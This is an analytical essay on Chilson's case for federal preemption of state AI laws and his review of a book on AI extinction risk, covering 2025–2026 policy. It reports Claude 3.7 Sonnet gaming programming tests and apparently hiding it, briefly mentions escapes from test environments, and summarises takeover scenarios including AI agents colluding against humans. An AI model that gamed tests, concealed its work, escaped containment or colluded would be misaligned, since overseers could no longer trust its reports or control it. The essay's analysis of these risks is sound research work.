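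None of this shows that regulation is the bigger threat. For that claim, Chilson relied on two well-known arguments: the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that established firms often shape regulation to keep out newcomers, and the point that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. He didn't estimate the cost of any state AI law in his testimony. Stigler's argument also applies to federal rules, including one that overrides state rules, if large companies help to write it.

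Chilson ended with six recommendations, most of them from the Action Plan comment. The first was for Congress to preempt restrictive state laws.

### Counting state AI bills

At both April hearings, Chilson said the states had introduced more than 900 AI bills since January. The Abundance Institute's March comment had put the number at over 700. Both figures came from MultiState, according to the footnotes in the comment and the Judiciary testimony.

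MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives totals of 635 bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The firm tracks bills for hundreds of clients with different interests, and its totals combine all their definitions of AI. They therefore include bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and funding to teach pupils about AI. They also include sandbox and "right to compute" bills, which Chilson recommends. The 2025 total, which he cited as a sign of overregulation, includes a right-to-compute bill that Montana's legislature took up that year.

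The Consumer Federation of America (2025) criticised the "1,000 bills" claim on these grounds, citing Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. It preferred a much narrower list, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), maintained by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Counts between these extremes appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025), Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* and the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), which cites a figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

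| Who counted | What the count includes | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, via IAPP | AI bills focused on the private sector | 589 | Not given |
| Brookings | AI measures in its own tracking, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development or use, directly or indirectly | 210 | 16 by July |
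| IAPP tracker, via Consumer Federation of America | General AI governance bills for private organisations in all sectors | 56 by July | 6 |
| Steven Adler | Bills that matter for frontier development | About 40 a year | Not given |

These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. MultiState's total is good evidence of legislators' interest in AI, which is how the firm presents it, and a rough guide to how much a company's lawyers have to read. It is a poor guide to how much the company has to do, since only 12 per cent of the 2025 bills became law that year and many of those put no duties on private firms.

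The small numbers have limits too. The IAPP's tracker leaves out laws on particular uses, such as hiring, although a company that sells hiring software has to obey them. Adler's estimate concerns the largest developers, while Chilson worries mostly about start-ups. The federation also pointed out that states introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, so a thousand AI bills are about 0.4 per cent of the total. That is true, but one badly written law can do damage however many other bills are introduced.

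Chilson needs to show that laws in force conflict by making different demands on the same product, at a real cost. Counting bills can't show that. It requires comparing the laws themselves, and people who have done so disagree. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, found that state AI law is not the "dire 'patchwork'" the administration describes. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, found in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that states were going separate ways. For example, Connecticut passed a narrowed bill, while New York's Senate approved a broad one with independent audits of high-risk systems.

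Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, are a useful test of whether state AI laws conflict, because many states have regulated them. MultiState counted twelve states with such laws by June 2026. The laws' common themes were telling users that they are talking to an AI, responding to signs of suicidal thinking, and giving minors extra protection. A company could probably satisfy most of these laws with one careful design. Chilson could reply that the strictest state would then set the design for everyone, but that is a different complaint from the one about conflicting laws.

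### The case for preemption

That complaint is central to *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter that Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's main advocacy group, sent to Congress on 28 January 2026. Chilson was one of 43 signatories and signed as the Abundance Institute's Head of AI Policy. Most signatories came from free-market and conservative groups, but they also included NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade associations whose members include some of the largest technology companies.

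The signers asked Congress to suspend "certain" state AI laws for a limited time while it writes a national framework. They argued that AI systems operate across state lines, so a few states can set rules for people who never elected their legislators. They also argued that differing rules raise costs, which large firms can absorb and start-ups cannot, and that this weakens the United States against foreign competitors. Existing general laws would still apply to AI.

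The argument about democracy is the strongest of these. Texans cannot vote in California, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. But the same is true of many products sold nationally, and Congress does not usually suspend state law before it has a replacement. The letter is also vague on the most important points. It does not name any state law that should be preempted, specify how long the pause should last, or give an example of two laws that conflict.

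Preemption is also in tension with Chilson's earlier advice to push decisions down and limit central power. In the first April hearing, he held up Utah's AI law, a state experiment, as a model. Utah had extended ordinary consumer protection to AI and set up a sandbox, whose first participant was a mental wellness app for teenagers. His best reply is that blocking a state rule doesn't necessarily move the decision to Washington. If Congress puts little in its place, the decision moves down to companies and their customers. This reply is consistent with his earlier advice, but it depends on the federal framework staying limited, and the letter leaves the framework's contents open.

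Colorado's experience supports both sides. Chilson and Smith had described the state's 2024 AI Act as a law "that no one knows how to implement", and they were largely right. The state rewrote the act before its main duties took effect. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination and relies mostly on notices to consumers. The state made a mistake, heard complaints and corrected it, much as Chilson argues institutions should. Federal pressure may have helped, though. MultiState attributes a general slowdown in state AI regulation in early 2026 partly to that pressure and partly to industry opposition.

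### The case against, and the position in December 2026

Opponents of preemption have mostly argued about who has the power to impose it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested each step the administration has taken. After the December 2025 order, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC said offered little protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the commission cannot preempt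 state law.

Butler is right on the narrow point. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but it can't strike down a state law, which requires a court, or broadly preempt state laws without a statute. Congress has been reluctant to pass such a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

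In the main attempt since then, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

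Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than what Chilson asked for in 2025. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general law, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect minors. Most of the 1,208 bills in MultiState's count would therefore fall outside it. But those three areas are the core of the new state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 covers transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois has added mandatory audits starting in 2028.

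In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would survive, but a state's 60-day deadline would not. The kind of preemption Chilson has supported would override California's deadline. Under floor preemption, someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one requires faster reporting and the other stricter audits.

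The midterm elections have made a floor more likely. Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, observes that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, but sees room for a modest compromise. Deadlock seems at least as likely and would leave the state laws in place.

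California enacted another group of AI laws in September 2026, including one that requires human review before an automated system can dismiss a worker. In Texas, where Democrats won the governorship and the state House in November, legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November for the session that opens in January.

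## The argument against existential risk from AI, 2025 to 2026

Chilson's preference for case-by-case enforcement assumes that society can survive the first injury and learn from it. That assumption fails if AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI poses this risk. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risk, and Soares is its president. Chilson (2026) reviewed their book in the February/March issue of Reason, a libertarian magazine, under the title *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

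In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nothing in physics rules it out. Engineers grow such systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. A system trained to succeed at hard tasks will act as though it wants things, as a chess program acts as though it wants to win. Its goals may differ from the ones its trainers had in mind, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep humans around, and humans would lose a fight against it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus,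 2025) sets out this argument at length and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not worried about any system that exists now.

Chilson doubts that AI systems will be agents with aims of their own. He also doubts that a superintelligent agent could control the world if someone built one.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that this merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't clear the traffic. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent machine is by definition an agent that shapes the world, and the book has assumed what it needed to prove.

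The book's online resources separate prediction and steering more sharply than this suggests. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* starts from the fact that a trainer can score predictions objectively. Suppose a model's estimate is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue, and its trainer rewards it with whatever probability it gave to the actual colour. An honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The website gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Answering "100 per cent blue" scores 0.8 on average, so the model learns to exaggerate. If the trainer uses the logarithm of the probability instead, the average score for answering q is 0.8 × log q + 0.2 × log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. The honest answer now scores best, and good predictors converge on the same answers whatever they are made of.

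No such rule exists for goals, since two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. More computing power and data will tend to correct a system's forecasts, but will not by themselves correct its goals.

The definition therefore doesn't specify what a system steers towards, and it can't establish that anyone will build systems that steer. Chilson is right that this needs separate evidence. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction takes planning, because a physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Chilson replies that this shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it would not control the weather.

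That reply is sound, and it points to a real alternative, which is to settle for tools that mostly predict. Another review, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, praises the book's division of intelligence but argues that there is plenty of room to improve prediction without giving AI much more drive to do anything else. Companies will decide on commercial grounds whether to stop there, and so far they have not.

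### What AI agents can do

Chilson describes language models as "prediction without steering". He accepts that companies now build agents from them, but says the parts that set goals, plan and execute "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques" and are "crafted, not grown". This account of agents was out of date when the review appeared.

Chilson has in mind the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge body of text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. In each attempt it writes out reasoning, issues commands, reads the results and tries again. An automatic test checks whether the bug is gone, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the moves in successful attempts more likely. The model still produces one token at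 a time, but training now favours tokens that lead to success, whether or not they resemble existing text.

To make an agent, engineers surround the model with software that passes its commands to tools and returns the output. People write this software by hand, and it can impose firm limits, such as which files the agent may open. In some agents it also fixes the order of the steps, and Chilson's description fits those fairly well. In the most capable agents, a person supplies the goal, but the model, which is trained rather than written by hand, does most of the planning. It works out the steps, chooses the next one and judges when the job is done.

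That part is hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. Researchers can read every number in a model and record its internal activity, but they still can't predict its response to a new prompt from this, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Altering the numbers and watching what changes also helps. Chilson would probably accept this about language models, since he agrees that engineers grow them, but it applies to agents too once the model does the planning.

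Chilson also argues that steering requires feedback, memory, actuators (ways of acting on the world) and persistent goals. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent that completes a 27-hour programming job has to notice its failures, remember what it tried, operate tools and keep to one aim, so it meets Chilson's requirements at least until the job ends. The escapes from test environments that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed are further evidence that AI agents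 can meet them.

So it is false that systems built on language models have "no ability to act in the world". Whether capable agents would turn on humans is a separate question, and much of the disagreement is about what "wanting" means. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines it by behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles. The much-discussed post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats skill at long tasks and wanting, in this sense, as nearly the same thing.

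What seems the best objection came from a commenter there, who argued that a system may be very good at finding the action that maximises X without wanting X. One test is to ask it to maximise Y and see whether it still pursues X or applies the same skill to Y. Today's agents mostly switch to Y. The same model will repair a database and then plan a holiday when asked. This is somewhat reassuring and supports Chilson's picture of AI as a tool.

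The post's reply is that an agent's real target may not be the one its developers trained it on, but "a tangled web of correlates". There is small-scale evidence for this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from the book's website, cites Anthropic's own report that its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Some users said the model hid what it had done. Nobody had asked for this behavior, which is what one would expect if training had rewarded passing tests more reliably than writing good programs. But cheating on a test is very different from plotting against developers, and Anthropic noticed the cheating.

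### Markets and other complex systems

The rest of Chilson's argument would hold even if AI systems do steer, and it applies the theory of emergent order from his 2021 book. Markets, Hayek's example, both predict and steer, and they have brought prosperity although nobody fully understands them. People also grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry. Chilson concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares mistake a lack of complete understanding for a lack of control.

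Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree about markets. On their website, they describe the stock market as a system that forecasts share prices better than almost anyone can, though only in that narrow domain. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, they use it to illustrate how hard it is to spot the errors of something much better informed than oneself, but neither passage discusses prosperity.

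However, a market produces what people will pay for because it is made up of people. If they all stopped eating meat tomorrow, farmers would soon stop raising cattle. An AI system gets its direction from training, and the dispute is over whether that direction matches what people want. Trade would not necessarily protect people either. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that economic theory predicts mutual gains from trade only under certain conditions, and that these probably would not hold with a superintelligence, which could take what it wanted without paying.

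The farming example has a different problem, which is that early farmers could learn by trial and error. When a crop failed in one valley, people in the next could plant something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Chilson's examples do disprove the general rule that anything people grow without understanding must be dangerous, but the book's argument doesn't depend on that rule. Chilson had already conceded in 2021 that some emergent orders are terrible.

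He has a better point about competition. To learn about the world, a superintelligence would have to act in it, as one actor among many, and markets, societies and ecosystems would react to what it did. Kraus similarly argues that by the time a superintelligence exists, it may face billions of people and perhaps billions of highly competent AI agents that could try to stop it. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude humans. Kraus replies that getting the agents' goals to fit human interests, known as alignment, may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

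This is a reasonable hope, but it makes Chilson's argument depend on progress in alignment, a problem he says the book turns into a tautology. Markets also offer little protection by themselves, since sellers will provide computing power to any customer who can pay.

### The limits of prediction

Chilson's last argument about power is that more intelligence would not bring control, because no intelligence can efficiently predict the systems he calls computationally irreducible. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* explains that the only way to learn the result of such a process is to run it or simulate it in full. Chaos is a different obstacle to prediction. A chaotic system may follow exact laws, but tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until the forecast is worthless.

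Pinball shows how severely chaos can limit prediction. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. An initial error e becomes e × 5^n after n collisions. A machine might measure the ball's starting position a million times more precisely than a human could, but since 5^9 is about two million, it could predict fewer than nine collisions further ahead. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes more generally that chaos puts provable ceilings on some abilities and that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

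Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such limits exist. They write that "more advanced" does not mean "omniscient", and that even a superintelligence could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. Their argument requires only that the machine have an advantage over humans. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen can't foresee a whole game against an amateur, but he will win it. Chilson's argument counts against "omnipotent control", but a machine would need less than that to defeat people who face the same uncertainty with less ability.

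*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same argument would imply that humans can't plan or build, yet they do both without being able to forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities that exist, and nobody has shown this. People can also sometimes control what they can't predict. A double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that instability even makes a system easier to control, because small pushes have large effects.

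The limits still affect how fast things could go wrong. In the book's story, an AI called Sable starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus doubts that such inventions would come easily, especially to a system only moderately smarter than humans, because simulation can replace only some of the experiments. If Kraus is right, people would have more time to notice and respond.

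### Serious risk without near-certain doom

Several reviewers thought the book overconfident but did not dismiss the danger. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* jokingly proposes a rebuttal whose title would promise "Low Odds Anyone Dies" along with serious challenges that merit global cooperation. Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Kraus thinks three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but he also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

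Kraus's third question now has a partial answer. He found it implausible that Sable could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, in a world where its makers did no real safety testing and there was no meaningful regulation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported. By then AI developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities, and some of their leaders were asking for legislation. This supports Kraus's view that society would react before superintelligence arrived, but it doesn't necessarily mean the reaction would be good enough.

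Chilson's best arguments support about the same conclusion as Kraus's. He demands extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim, which is fair when the claim is near-certain extinction but much less effective when the claim is, say, a 1 per cent chance of extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance would still mean 83 million expected deaths, and no government would ignore a danger of that size from any other source. The review gives no probability of its own.

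The AI risks Chilson accepts are cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption, and he wants "thoughtful governance" to address them. These are not clearly separate from the existential risk he rejects. If an AI agent breaks into a computer network while carrying out an ordinary task, that is both a cybersecurity incident and a small example of a system doing harm that nobody intended.

### The ban and the calls for a slowdown

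Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor powerful computers and forbid anyone to hold more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. They also want governments to destroy rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* suggests that enforcing the plan could itself start a nuclear war that would wipe out humanity.

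Chilson slightly overstates the plan when he writes that all AI research would have to stop. In the passage Kraus quotes, the ban covers research "that could result in superintelligence". The difference may be small in practice, because the same algorithms often serve many purposes. *Why a research ban?* proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. It guesses that this would deter 99.9 per cent of people. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage.

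Most people accept intrusive policing of nuclear material such as uranium because they believe it is dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares were right about superintelligence, their ban would be terrible but justified, so Chilson's charge that it is authoritarian depends on his other arguments. Those arguments are strong enough to make a ban on this scale hard to justify on present evidence, but they don't rule out milder measures.

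In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks the bill in terms close to Chilson's.

The heads of AI companies have asked for something milder. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, signed too. In remarks quoted in TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

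Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed and advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

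Most of the review's case against a permanent global ban does not apply to a plan like this, but its warning about power does. Chilson feared that talk of extinction would lead people to hand control of AI to governments and established firms, and these proposals come from established firms. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

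The companies' own explanation is awkward for Chilson, who believes in emergent order. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly think they may soon have to slow down, but none of whom can risk doing so alone. Nobody designed the race between them, and each company adds to it by responding sensibly to its rivals. Chilson's usual remedy for a bad order is for individuals and institutions to change their own conduct, but these companies say they can't risk doing that alone.
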